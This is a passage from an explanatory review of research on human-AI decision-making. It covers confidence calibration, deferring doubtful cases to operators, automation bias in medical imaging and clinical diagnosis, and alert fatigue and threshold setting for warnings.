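Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. With the overconfident AI, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while $w$ rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. At those values, a person who saw a stated confidence of 60% would expect about 70% accuracy at the start and about 32% at the end. People who failed to learn the reversed signal ended with $w$ close to zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence.

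Conditions outside the laboratory are much less favourable. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a reading was right, or may never find out. The signal in this experiment was also so informative that an ideal observer could have used it to be right 97% of the time. Experience can teach people to adjust the cutoff they use, but it cannot help them separate right answers from wrong ones if both get similar scores. Reversed signals do occur in practice, as with the surgical classifier that was more confident on unfamiliar frames than on familiar ones.

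### True of the model or useful to the person

The signal that helps people most might not be the most accurate one. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) provides the clearest support so far for this idea. In a preregistered experiment, 300 beginners estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that indicates cancer when there are too many. They judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each one. They then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged 180 without help.

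The AI was about 94% accurate, but its probabilities were too cautious because it had learned from human estimates. One group saw these probabilities. Another saw recalibrated ones, which matched the AI's accuracy and were therefore at most 10% or at least 90% for most cells. The third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's own calibration. Among people who saw them, the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 0.063 to 0.041, equivalent to a typical gap falling from 25 percentage points to 20. The other two groups barely changed. Beginners were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The recalibrated AI's estimates were just as extreme, but it was right often enough to justify them, so they gave beginners no example of the caution they needed.

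The improvement was limited. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. Those who saw the cautious probabilities learned to be less certain in general, but did not get better than the others at telling which cells were difficult. The test also took place in the same session, so the effect may not last.

Some evidence favours exaggerating the AI's confidence instead. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI expressed more extreme confidence, because they trusted it more. If doctors reject too many of a good model's predictions, an exaggerated score could bring their trust closer to the right level. A designer who cares only about results could therefore exaggerate confidence during live decisions and understate it during training.

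One reason to keep the score accurate in live use is that people use probabilities for more than deciding whether to accept a prediction. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 20%. If the model's calibrated estimate is 8% but a display softened for beginners shows 25%, she will order a biopsy that her rule doesn't call for. The right distortion also differs between people, since an exaggerated score that helps a sceptical doctor would harm one who already over-trusts the model. And exaggeration may wear off wherever people receive feedback. Li and Steyvers found that 50 rounds were enough for most people to see through it.

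Li and Steyvers suggest that if operators can correct a model's scores themselves, designers might accept worse accidental miscalibration in exchange for, say, a more accurate model. That would be reasonable only where operators see outcomes quickly and often, and new staff would still make mistakes while learning to correct the scores.

The blood-cell study proposes keeping the calibrated probability available to users and treating any altered version as a separate teaching signal, with an explicit purpose and rules for its use. This is a sensible way to resolve most of the dispute, because a hospital can use cautious probabilities in training and accurate ones on the ward. The experiment did not test whether the cautious probabilities would still teach people who knew they had been altered.

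### When advice is sure to help

Even a perfectly rational operator may be unable to benefit from a model if she does not know how its errors relate to her own. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) proved the conditions under which such an operator can be sure of doing better with the model's advice than alone. This is a weaker result than showing that she would also do better than the model.

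Suppose a doctor estimates the severity of each patient's illness on a numerical scale. Let $\theta$ be the true severity, $H$ her best estimate from her own evidence, and $A$ the model's prediction. She can compare $A$ with $H$ on many patients, but she rarely learns $\theta$, so she does not know how accurate the model is. She wants a rule for combining $A$ with $H$ that reduces her average squared error at every level of model accuracy she considers possible.

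The answer depends on two covariances, which are positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Let $\delta$ be the smallest covariance she considers possible between the model's predictions and the truth. Let $\gamma$ be the largest she considers possible between the model's errors and her own. A rule of the kind she wants, which adds a fixed positive multiple of the model's prediction to her estimate, exists exactly when

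$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise, meaning that it occurs even among patients who are equally ill. The best reduction in average squared error that she can guarantee is

$$\frac{\left(\delta\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Var}(H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)} - \gamma\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}$$

Suppose true severity has a variance of 100. The doctor's estimates have a variance of 50, half of which is noise, and her average squared error is 50. The model's predictions also have a variance of 50, and she is sure that their covariance with the truth is at least 40. Then $\delta$ times the fraction is 20, and her guaranteed result depends on how much the errors overlap.

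| Largest possible covariance of errors ($\gamma$) | Guaranteed reduction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (errors tend to cancel) | 18 | 32 |
| 0 (errors unrelated) | 8 | 42 |
| 10 (some shared errors) | 2 | 48 |
| 20 or more | None | 50 |

The model is equally informative about the truth in every row. In the last row, the doctor can't rule out that the model merely repeats her own mistakes, so no rule of this kind is sure to help. If she knew exactly how the model's predictions related to the truth and to her estimates, she could benefit whenever they contained information that her own evidence lacked. Guidance about what the model does well and badly, such as Schäfer and colleagues gave, may help by supplying part of this knowledge.

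The result does not cover confidence scores that change from case to case. Its exact formula assumes normally distributed errors, but Byun and Wilder show that unrelated or opposed errors are enough to guarantee a gain under broader conditions. The result is consistent with the experiment on predicting incomes, where people and the model did poorly on the same cases.

The researchers also found shared errors when they compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. On questions about future events, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96, and combining the forecasts brought no improvement over the best use of the human forecasts alone. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and the improvement was about 3%. The researchers then instructed the model to reason against the obvious view. This made its own predictions of the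 experiments less accurate, raising the average squared error from 0.029 to 0.035. But its errors now tended to be in the opposite direction to the human errors, with a correlation of −0.34, and the improvement from combining the two rose to about 6%.

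## Withholding the prediction and leaving the case to the operator

A confidence score leaves the doubtful prediction on the screen, where it can still sway the operator, while deferral withholds it. Where a warning tool would show "pneumonia, 55%" with a caution beside it, a deferring tool shows only a notice that the case is left to the doctor. This keeps a wrong prediction from misleading her, but it also deprives her of a correct one. Ruggieri and Pugnana, in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, distinguish handing a case to a human expert from giving no output, passing the case to another model, and telling the user how uncertain a prediction is.

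Deferral can work in two ways. In some systems, the operator decides every case but sees no prediction for some of them. In others, the model decides the cases where its confidence is high, and the operator sees only the rest.

### Chow's rule

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on classifiers that may refuse to answer. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is right, the tool should defer when

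$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}} > c_{\text{review}}$$

Suppose a wrong reading of an X-ray costs $1,000 on average and a doctor's review costs $50. The tool should leave the case to the doctor whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

Some errors usually cost more than others. Suppose a missed pneumonia costs $2,000, a needless treatment costs $200, and a review still costs $50. If the model puts the probability of pneumonia at $q$, clearing the patient costs $2{,}000q$ on average and treating costs $200(1-q)$. Both cost more than a review when $q$ is between 2.5% and 75%. The tool should therefore defer an X-ray with a 5% probability of pneumonia but accept the model's answer for one with 80%, even though the model gives its answer a higher probability in the first case (95%).

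The rule works only with accurate probabilities, and the examples also assume that the doctor is always right. If she misreads 20% of the deferred images, a review in the first example costs an average of $250 ($50 plus 20% of $1,000), and deferring saves money only when the model's chance of error is above 25%.

### Learning to defer

Pearson (2024) explains in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that simple rejection uses only the model's confidence, while learning to defer also estimates how likely each available person is to be right about the case. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of reading an infant's X-ray correctly, a general physician has a 60% chance, and a paediatrician has a 90% chance. Simple rejection might send the image to either doctor. Learning to defer sends it to the paediatrician, or keeps the model's answer if only the general physician is on duty.

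The method can help most when people and models make mistakes on different cases. Bondi and colleagues used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which volunteers had sorted by whether they showed animals. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 99.4% of the time.

To estimate a person's strengths, the software needs many of that person's past decisions. Most workplaces have only one person review each case, so the records seldom show what others would have decided. Some researchers therefore simulate reviewers. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. An accurate assignment system may also defer cases from some groups more often than from others, with the consequences for fairness described earlier.

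### Deferral when fraud changes

Estimates from past cases go out of date when conditions change, and fraudsters change their methods on purpose. Pearson studied this problem with a synthetic dataset of a million applications for bank accounts. One model flagged suspicious applications, about 12% of which were fraudulent. An assignment system then gave each flagged application to a second model or to one of up to five simulated analysts. To imitate changing conditions, Pearson randomly altered a fifth of the test applications. The second model ranked fraudulent applications above honest ones with an AUC of 0.68 on unaltered applications, but did no better than chance on the most heavily altered ones.

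Pearson proposed two remedies. One uses a conformal test to send unfamiliar applications straight to an analyst, and uses learning to defer for the rest. (The sepsis model COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" for unfamiliar cases.) The other uses learning to defer for every application but pulls the estimated probabilities towards 50% as applications become less familiar.

The table shows the weighted total of errors per 100 flagged applications when five analysts handled 40% of them. A missed fraud counts as 1, and refusing an honest customer counts as about 0.06.

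| Assignment method | Only categories altered | Medium alteration | Heavy alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.31 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Unfamiliar cases to analysts, the rest to the model | 5.23 | 5.71 | 5.75 |
| Learning to defer | 5.07 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Learning to defer, softened probabilities | 4.80 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Unfamiliar cases to analysts, learning to defer for the rest | 4.81 | 5.25 | 4.83 |

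Ordinary learning to defer beat simple rejection when the changes were mild but did worse when they were larger. The combined method in the last row did better under heavy alteration than under medium alteration, because heavily altered applications are easier to recognise. Softened probabilities worked less well on heavily altered applications because that method never puts the model's chance of being right below 50%, so some unfamiliar applications still went to the model. In a 2026 paper that shares the thesis's title, Pearson, Alves and colleagues conclude that a system should switch between deferral policies according to its uncertainty.

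Pearson simulated the analysts, generating their decisions by flipping correct answers at chosen rates. On the test applications, these simulated analysts were more accurate on average than the model. The comparison between methods is still informative, since each gave the analysts the same amount of work. But a real analyst may judge a new kind of fraud as poorly as the model does, in which case sending her the unfamiliar applications would help much less.

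### The assumption behind the simulations

Simulated analysts also cannot react to the news that the model has deferred. Tests that use real people's decisions often have the same gap. Researchers collect answers from people and from a model separately, then calculate how a team would have performed. If the model keeps a share $c$ of the cases, the calculated accuracy is

$$A = c\,a_{\text{model}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{person}}$$

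where $a_{\text{model}}$ is the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and $a_{\text{person}}$ is people's accuracy on the other cases when they worked alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, spell out what this takes for granted: a person who hears that the model has deferred decides exactly as she would if there were no model.

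Suppose a model keeps 80% of X-rays and reads 95% of those correctly, and doctors working alone read 75% of the rest correctly. The formula gives a team accuracy of 91%. If the deferral message lowered the doctors' accuracy to 60%, the team would achieve 88%, but the formula would still give 91%.

Some impressive results depend on this assumption. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch scheme in which AI reads a mammogram alone when it is confident and radiologists read the others. Applied to more than 40,000 past examinations, the scheme would have cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many women they recalled or how many cancers they found. The radiologists had read those images in the ordinary way, so the result cannot show how they would read only the cases the AI had left to them.

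A deferral message may make people look harder because it marks the case as difficult, but they may also take it as a hint about the answer. What the AI displays does affect how hard people try. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when they saw a confident prediction.

### A deferral message on its own

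Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption with 198 people recruited online. Each person judged whether an animal was present in 80 of the Serengeti photographs. The model had deferred on all of them, and the researchers picked the set so that the model's predictions were right exactly half the time. For 20 photographs, people saw no message. For the other 60, they saw that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

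| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. They scored 3.5 points higher than with no message, a statistically significant difference. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate, but they did not measure how long anyone looked.

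On photographs that the model had misclassified, people who saw only its prediction did worse than guessing. They were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% under the other three conditions. Seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on these photographs and raised it by 5.1 points on those the model had classified correctly. The gain was smaller because most people already agreed with the model when it was right, which left fewer wrong answers for the prediction to correct.

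The even split between right and wrong predictions somewhat exaggerates the harm from showing them. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs on which it deferred. With that mix and the same gains and losses, seeing the prediction would leave people about 0.7 points worse off, instead of 1.8.

The experiment also shows that deferral can achieve little when a case is hard for people as well as the model. Without seeing the model's predictions, people were right on 66% of the photographs it had classified correctly and on about half of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. The volunteers' 96% accuracy on ordinary photographs would have been a very poor predictor of these results.

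### Withholding one answer among several

Jabbour and colleagues tested deferral on 259 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine US states. The cases came from real hospital records of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient may have any combination of them. A model trained on X-rays and patient records gave each cause a score from 0 to 100.

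Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the scores. For the second group, the tool replaced unreliable scores with the message "the model defers to you". The screen for one patient might show a high score for pneumonia, a low one for heart failure and the deferral message for COPD. Before starting, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

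The table covers only the conditions for which the tool could withhold a score.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Unreliable scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to give needless treatment and to miss treatment that was needed. Withholding those scores brought needless treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Of every 100 conditions that needed treating, clinicians missed 11 more when the model deferred than when they had no model. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in this illness a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one.

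The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the gap between 62% and 55% in overall accuracy was not. The 5-point gain from withholding scores is uncertain because the researchers compared each AI group with the cases done without AI, not with the other AI group. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for some of the later errors.

The detector behind these results was unusually good because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which 28 of 135 scores to withhold. About nine in ten of the withheld scores were wrong. A tool in clinical use wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would show more wrong scores and withhold more correct ones.

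Clinicians who had used decision-support software before seemed to cope better with deferral. Their rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points for the rest. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. Still, training is easy to try, and trainers could stress that a deferred condition may well be present.

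### Why the two experiments disagree

Deferral helped people looking for animals in photographs but caused clinicians to miss more treatments. The most likely reason is that clinicians had three conditions to judge for each patient and usually still saw the model's scores for the other two when it withheld one, whereas people judging a photograph had only one question to answer and saw no other predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily as explanations, or that clinicians took a missing score to mean "no" despite the instructions. Either would lead to more missed treatments without an increase in unnecessary ones, which is the pattern the researchers found.

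A tool could avoid the problem by hiding every score for a patient as soon as one is doubtful, though neither study tried this. But for the 23 patients affected by deferral, it would remove 41 mostly accurate scores along with the 28 unreliable ones.

The baselines also differ. Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians before introducing any AI. Bondi and colleagues introduced the AI first, gave everyone practice with it, and then mixed photographs without a message among the others. Their comparison shows that a deferral message is better than no message for people who know an AI is involved. It does not show that those people did as well as they would have with no AI involved, an assumption the simulations depend on.

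### Flagging unfamiliar animals

Some models are built to report low confidence when an input belongs to none of their categories, so that a person can take over. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, presented at a Hawaii conference in 2025, Harris, Capiola and colleagues asked 130 people to supervise such a model as it sorted pictures of cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, people had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures and correct the labels. Five labels were wrong in each round, and a yellow border marked exactly those five. The labels stayed visible, so strictly speaking the study tested warnings rather than deferral.

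Half the participants dealt with errors on cats and dogs, and the other half with errors on squirrels and other small animals that the model had never learned to recognise. The second group said they understood better how the model worked, and they corrected errors slightly faster, in 9.1 seconds on average against 9.6. But they corrected only 4.25 of the five errors per round, compared with 4.57 for the first group.

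Harris and colleagues suggest complacency as one explanation, but say that such a small difference may be due to chance. Real people did the task, though the researchers had arranged the errors. Nobody worked without the borders, so the experiment can't show whether the borders helped. It does show that people can leave about one in seven errors uncorrected even when a flawless detector marks every one. Several participants distrusted the borders and checked every picture anyway, which defeats the purpose of handing over only the doubtful ones.

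### Mammography

Radiologists have good reason to want doubtful predictions hidden. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study with a test set of 60 mammograms. When the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers found) than those who used it.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes an approach presented in late 2026 in which software sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions, and an uncertain zone where it prompts radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Sensitivity averaged 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Neither specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) nor AUC differed significantly.

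The study compared ways of reading, but Hall doesn't say how many readers or cases it included, and one of the researchers called for larger reader studies. Cancer must also have been far more common in the test set than among women who attend screening, because about a third of the negative results from unassisted reading were wrong.

In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) tested deferral in the opposite direction, from an unsure radiologist to the AI. Four junior radiologists in Iran, with two to five years' experience of mammography, each read 300 cases before and after seeing the AI's output. They could mark a breast as uncertain by choosing one of two standard categories, "incomplete assessment" or "probably benign". The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI's verdict had replaced the radiologist's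 in those cases.

The calculated specificity was 91.1% and the sensitivity 70.5%. The size of the improvement depends on how one counts the uncertain readings in the radiologists' unaided results, and the paper counts them in two ways.

| | Unaided, first count | Unaided, second count | AI decides uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.8% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Specificity | 83.6% | 87.3% | 91.1% |

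The scheme finds many more cancers by the first count, but by the second its gain in sensitivity is about 3 percentage points and not statistically significant. The gain in specificity remains. The share of readings that would lead to a recall fell from 18.9% to 15.9%.

The radiologists read the images and saw the AI's output, but they never worked under a rule that gave the AI the final decision. A radiologist who knew that "uncertain" meant handing over the decision might use the label more often to save effort, or less often to keep control. Either would change which cases the AI decides, but the calculation assumes those cases stay the same.

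## False alarms and alert fatigue

If most warnings are false alarms, the operator may stop responding to all of them, including those that flag real errors. The share of false alarms depends on both the detector and how often the model is wrong.

### How rare errors produce false alarms

Warning precision, the share of warnings that are correct, depends on three numbers. Let $e$ be the share of cases the model gets wrong, $r$ the share of those errors the tool catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct predictions that the tool flags anyway. Then

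$$\text{warning precision} = \frac{e\,r}{e\,r + (1-e)\,f}$$

Suppose the hospital's pneumonia model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 20 wrong because they are out of scope. A detector that catches 90% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate gives 18 correct warnings. It also flags 98 of the 980 X-rays that the model read correctly. Only 18 of the 116 warnings, or about 16%, are correct.

For half the warnings to be right, the tool could raise only 18 false alarms, a rate of about 1.8%. It would have to cut its false alarms by more than four fifths while still catching as many errors.

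Improving the model makes the warnings less precise. The table keeps the same detector and changes only the number of errors.

| Model errors per 1,000 X-rays | Correct warnings | False alarms | Warning precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Patients are safer with the better model. But half of the warnings used to point to a real error, and now only one in twelve or one in fifty does, so a doctor may conclude that the tool has broken. Precision could fall even faster in practice if retraining mostly fixes the errors that are easiest to detect.

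The problem is most extreme in security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on a computer network. A survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cites a recent measurement at one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. At that rate, an AI filter that passed on 99% of the real alerts and just 1% of the others would still send analysts about 100 false alerts for each real one. According to the survey, analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or by skimming for the highest severity scores, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

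### Setting the threshold from costs and capacity

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula, written for security alerts, which works equally well for warnings about a model. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's output is wrong. Silence costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ on average, and a warning costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$, where $c_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of a needless review. The tool should warn when

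$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

This formula is Chow's rule without the penalty for a review that finds a real error. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless review, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A case at that threshold is ten times as likely to be a false alarm as a real error, but a warning is still justified under the formula. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that the threshold was set badly.

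Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the formula only in simulation, on a public collection of network traffic. Its weighted error total was far lower than that of a hypothetical analyst who escalates only above 70% confidence. The same ten-to-one weighting of errors was used to set the threshold and score the result, so a large gain was likely from the start.

The formula also assumes that operators act on every warning. The next table compares a hypothetical detector at two thresholds, the loose one used above and a strict one that catches 60% of errors with a 1% false-alarm rate. Losses are in units of one needless review.

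| Per 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them misread | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 18 | 12 |
| False alarms | 98 | 10 |
| Missed errors | 2 | 8 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 118 | 90 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 138 | 170 |
| The same, if doctors act on 50% of loose warnings and 90% of strict ones | 269 | 193 |

If doctors heed every warning, the loose threshold becomes the better choice once a miss is worse than about 15 needless reviews. In the last row, doctors have begun to ignore the noisier tool, and the strict threshold is better even when a miss is as bad as 20 needless reviews. A hospital that sets its threshold only by weighing misses against needless reviews may therefore choose one that is too loose, and it can correct this only by measuring how often staff respond to warnings.

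Staff time also limits how many warnings a hospital can use. Suppose the doctors can recheck 30 of every 1,000 X-rays. If the tool issues 116 warnings and they pick 30 at random, they will find about five errors. If the tool ranks the X-rays by score and flags only the top 30, they will find at least the 12 errors that the strict threshold catches. The hospital should set the threshold at the score of the 30th case. If the harm from missed errors justifies a lower threshold, the hospital needs more reviewers.

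Raising the alert threshold can increase precision. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes software that looks for unusual treatment decisions, such as a missing drug order, by comparing each patient with similar earlier ones. To filter out brief oddities, it alerts only if the decision still looks unusual the next day. Fifteen critical care specialists reviewed 222 of its alerts on heart-surgery patients. They judged between 25% and 66% worth raising, depending on the group of alerts, with the highest rate among the strongest outliers. The specialists worked from past records, so the study could not test whether doctors on a ward would have responded.

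### Choosing a threshold for unknown conditions

A hospital can tune a threshold on past cases, but it wants protection against conditions it has not met yet. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They combined three collections of photographs, two image classifiers and four detectors, and exposed each combination to nine threats of the kinds that Guérin and colleagues had used. For each threat, they tuned the threshold in four ways:

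1. on ordinary images only;
2. on ordinary images and samples of the coming threat;
3. on ordinary images and samples of the eight other threats;
4. on ordinary images and samples of all nine.

They then tested each threshold on new ordinary images mixed with the coming threat, and counted how many of the model's errors it caught. Tuning each threshold with two different measures gave 1,728 results.

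Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on samples of the threat the classifier would later face. Without advance knowledge of that threat, the best method was to tune on ordinary images alone, not on samples of other threats. Adding samples of the right threat to a mixture of eight others made no significant difference. In one closely examined example, the mixture contained strange images that the classifier got right and almost invisible attacks that it got wrong. This made the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more, which led to a poor threshold.

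A hospital that knows it will buy a new scanner should therefore get sample images from that scanner before setting the threshold. If it does not know what will change, a general collection of odd images is unlikely to help. The result also casts doubt on published detector tests in which researchers tuned the threshold on the same kind of unfamiliar image they tested it on.

The measure used for tuning matters too. One common choice, the F1 score, combines precision with the share of errors caught. In 116 of 864 early trials it led to a threshold that rejected every image. Dang and colleagues got the best results on ordinary images with the geometric mean of two rates:

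$$g = \sqrt{r\,(1-f)}$$

This measure ignores how rare errors are, so it can favour a tool that raises many false alarms. In the invented example, the loose threshold scores 0.90 and the strict one 0.77, however disruptive a false alarm is. A hospital where the model rarely makes errors should instead compare thresholds using its own error rate and its own estimates of the harm from false alarms and missed errors.

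### What an override rate measures

Hospitals have used prescription alerts for much longer than warnings about AI. A drug alert warns a doctor of a possible problem with an order, such as an interaction between two drugs, and the doctor can override it by confirming the order. Later papers often repeat that doctors override 49% to 96% of these alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg, which van der Sijs (2009) reprints in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

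The review covered 17 papers, nine of which gave figures. The 49% is for alerts about definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate rose to 73% within five years. The 96% is for medium-severity drug interactions in primary care. The range leaves out alerts about serious overdoses, which doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of the time. It also leaves out a Canadian study with rates of 35% and 43% for two types of alert, which the reviewers attributed to how that study sorted its alerts. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) departs from the source by giving the same figures as a rate of non-adherence in clinical monitoring generally and crediting them to a 2019 publication.

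Override rates have stayed high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

A doctor can be right to override an alert. The alert may be wrong. In the 2006 review, the two studies that checked whether alerts were correct found that 36.5% and 39% were wrong. An alert may also be correct but unhelpful, because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or the doctor already plans to monitor the risk. In one study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert. Accepting an alert can be a mistake if the patient loses a drug that was worth the risk.

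Likewise, in the X-ray example, a doctor who dismissed all 98 false alarms and acted on all 18 correct warnings would have an override rate of 84%, despite responding correctly to every warning.

But some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug interaction alerts from primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the figure may not apply to a typical prescriber. Actual harm appears to be much rarer. In three studies in the 2006 review, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts, and almost none were judged preventable in the two studies that checked.

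A hospital that wants to know whether its warnings work should have experts review a sample of cases, and count separately how often staff act on correct warnings and how often they dismiss false ones.

### Three explanations for alert fatigue

Operators might ignore warnings because they have learned that most are false, because they have too much else to do, or because they have grown used to seeing them (habituation). If false alarms are the cause, operators should respond again when the warnings become more accurate. If workload is the cause, they should respond again when work is quiet. If habituation is the cause, they should respond less over time even if every warning is correct.

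Laboratory experiments provide strong evidence that people discount unreliable alarms. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from many experiments in which people did one task while an automatic aid monitored another. The more often the aid's alarms were right, the more often people followed them without checking. Some people match probabilities, responding to about 70% of alarms if 70% are true.

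It is reasonable to discount warnings that are often false, but responding to them only as often as they are right is usually a poor way to do it. If a doctor responded to a random 16% of the 116 warnings in the X-ray example, she would catch about three of the 18 errors. She would do better to check every warning if missing an error were as bad as ten needless reviews, and to check none if it were only as bad as four.

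Operators can discount warnings without being tired of them. One of the Australian doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues said the alerts at work were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, so they caused no fatigue. The remedy for discounting is to make warnings more precise or give operators a quick way to tell which ones are true.

The evidence on workload is more mixed. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), in which people ran a simulated chemical plant. Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against further information, even when checking took more effort, but they went back to ignoring alarms when the researchers made their other task harder. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which hospital nurses who received more than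 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. If workload is the cause, the remedy is to send fewer warnings at busy moments.

The best-known field study, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), directly compared workload and habituation. It analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. They received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

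Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. The likelihood fell by a further 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so any pattern there would have been hard to detect.

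These results compare clinicians with one another, so they do not prove that an extra reminder makes the same person less attentive. Limited time could explain much of the first effect. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she had time to act on only a fixed number of them, a rise to 4.2 would cut her acceptance rate by 24%, even if she remained just as attentive.

Clinicians' responses to repeated reminders fit discounting at least as well as overload. They overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A clinician with a good reason to refuse a vaccine reminder in March will often still have that reason in June.

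Ancker and colleagues found no sign of habituation. Only one of six new reminders showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It concerned flu vaccines for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. However, six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier trial the researchers cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation would be a reason to retire old warnings or change their appearance, but the case for it is the weakest of the three.

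### The 70% rule

Designers sometimes quote a minimum reliability of about 70%, below which an aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

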